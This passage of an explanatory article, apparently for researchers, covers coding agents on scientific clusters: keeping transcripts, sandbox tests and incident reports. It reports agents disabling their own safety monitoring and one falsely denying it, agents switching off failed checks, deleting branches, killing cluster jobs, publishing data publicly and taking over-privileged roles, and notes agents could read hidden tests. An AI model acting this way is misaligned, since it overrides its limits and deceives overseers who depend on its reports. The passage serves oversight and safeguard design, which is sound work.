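A short visit is still worthwhile if the scientist checks something the agent did not write. The scientist can have Git list all changes to the tests and the instruction file since the last visit, and can run the comparison script themselves with new parameters. Both take a few minutes. Reading all the new code would take much longer, and human review was already the main constraint on speed in the NICAM port.

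### Two projects that lost their transcripts

Both cosmology projects whose errors the physicists recorded had lost their transcripts by the time anyone wanted to examine them. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts from the user's computer after 30 days, according to Anthropic's documentation. Baker and colleagues lost theirs this way before they realised the transcripts were valuable. The published history of spectroxide therefore relies on about 500 commits and on notes made at the time. Development took about two months, so the earliest transcripts could have been deleted before it finished.

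The transcripts for CLAX-PT were gone when the audit began, so Nguyen could not report what the model use had cost. The transcripts could also have shown who proposed each fix. For the redesign that ended the long stall, a Codex session survived from the day before the new design was committed, in which Nguyen asked for a similar change to a related calculation. That session supports Nguyen's account of who had the idea, but most of the other events have no comparable record.

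Baker and colleagues recommend archiving transcripts and audit records from the start and treating them as part of the software's history, like a laboratory notebook. They published the written records of their later audits with the code. Nguyen recommends publishing a log of the supervision with any scientific software that an agent helped write, and adding up the cost of each session as the work proceeds.

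In Claude Code, the setting `cleanupPeriodDays` controls how long transcripts are kept. Keeping them longer creates a different risk, because Classmethod's *I investigated the storage location and retention period* notes that a transcript can include any password or access key the agent read. The standard advice is to limit that exposure by shortening the period. A research group can keep its records and still limit exposure by copying transcripts to private storage and searching them for credentials before sharing any.

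The copy should also be somewhere the agent can't write. Auto mode blocks changes to transcripts by default, but its classifier can make mistakes, and a run with all checks off doesn't use it. Anthropic's hosted service keeps the session log outside the container so that the log survives if the container fails. On a cluster, an automatic copy to another account would serve both purposes.

Complete records matter most after an incident. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy cites the difficulty of reconstructing an agent's behaviour afterwards as one reason for extra safeguards on its clusters.

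### Incidents inside Anthropic

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence could explain why an agent would remove an obstacle to its task, but it explains the false denial less convincingly.

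Anthropic also describes three cases in which auto mode stopped Claude. In the first, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of containers, and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the second, it could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public site. In the third, it needed only to read billing data but tried to use a role with full control of the account.

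Anthropic attributes the deleted branches, the uploaded key and the database changes to overeagerness, in which the agent tries to help but takes steps the user did not intend. It distinguishes overeagerness from honest mistakes about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic said that it did not see such misalignment in practice.

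This explanation comes from the company that makes the models, and people can rarely tell from an action alone why an agent took it. An overeager agent and one working against the user could both disable a failed check with the same command. Blocking the command prevents the damage in either case, but the agent's reason matters more when someone has to decide whether to trust it with the next task.

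### What applies to a scientific cluster

Few solver projects involve a live database or a software release, but many involve shared storage and a machine that runs other people's jobs.

A container helps only if its limits work. Before a long run, a scientist can test them from inside the container by trying to open an outside website and write to a forbidden directory. Both attempts should fail. This test can reveal mistakes in the set-up, but it doesn't cover every way a capable agent might get out.

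Two agents in separate sessions may not be independent, because agents on a cluster often share a file system. A second agent assigned to write an independent solver may be able to read the first one's code. An agent that searches for the grading criteria might also find hidden tests stored under its own account. A group that relies on independent solvers or hidden tests should keep each agent's files and the tests under separate accounts.

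Anthropic's examples of honest mistakes include an agent believing that a shared resource exists only for testing. A scientist could cause the same mistake by writing an instruction file that describes a directory as a test copy but gives the path to the group's only copy of its observations. With read-only access to the real data, the agent could not delete or overwrite the observations.

The incident in which an agent switched off a failed check is the closest parallel to scientific work. Hypothetically, an agent asked to speed up a run on a cluster could switch off a slow comparison with the reference program, and one asked to free up disk space could delete the logs. A scientist can guard against both by keeping the comparison script and the logs where the agent can't change them.

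### What incident reports can show

An incident report can show that a failure is possible. One case of an agent trying to delete a job it had identified only by guessing is enough reason to limit which jobs an agent can cancel.

Incident reports cannot show how common a failure is. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases of overreach but did not say how many sessions they came from, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often such cases occur. Its rates of serious harm are shares of flagged sessions, which already looked suspicious, so they don't give the rate across all sessions. The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them and what it decides to publish, so the company with the most reports may simply have the best monitoring. The cheating rates from controlled tests are based on a known number of runs, but the tasks in those tests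 may differ from a group's own work.

A research group that keeps its transcripts can measure, over several projects, how often its agents overstep on its own cluster. It could count the commands that the classifier blocked or that somebody later regretted, and divide by the total number of commands. This rate would include only the oversteps that people or the classifier noticed.
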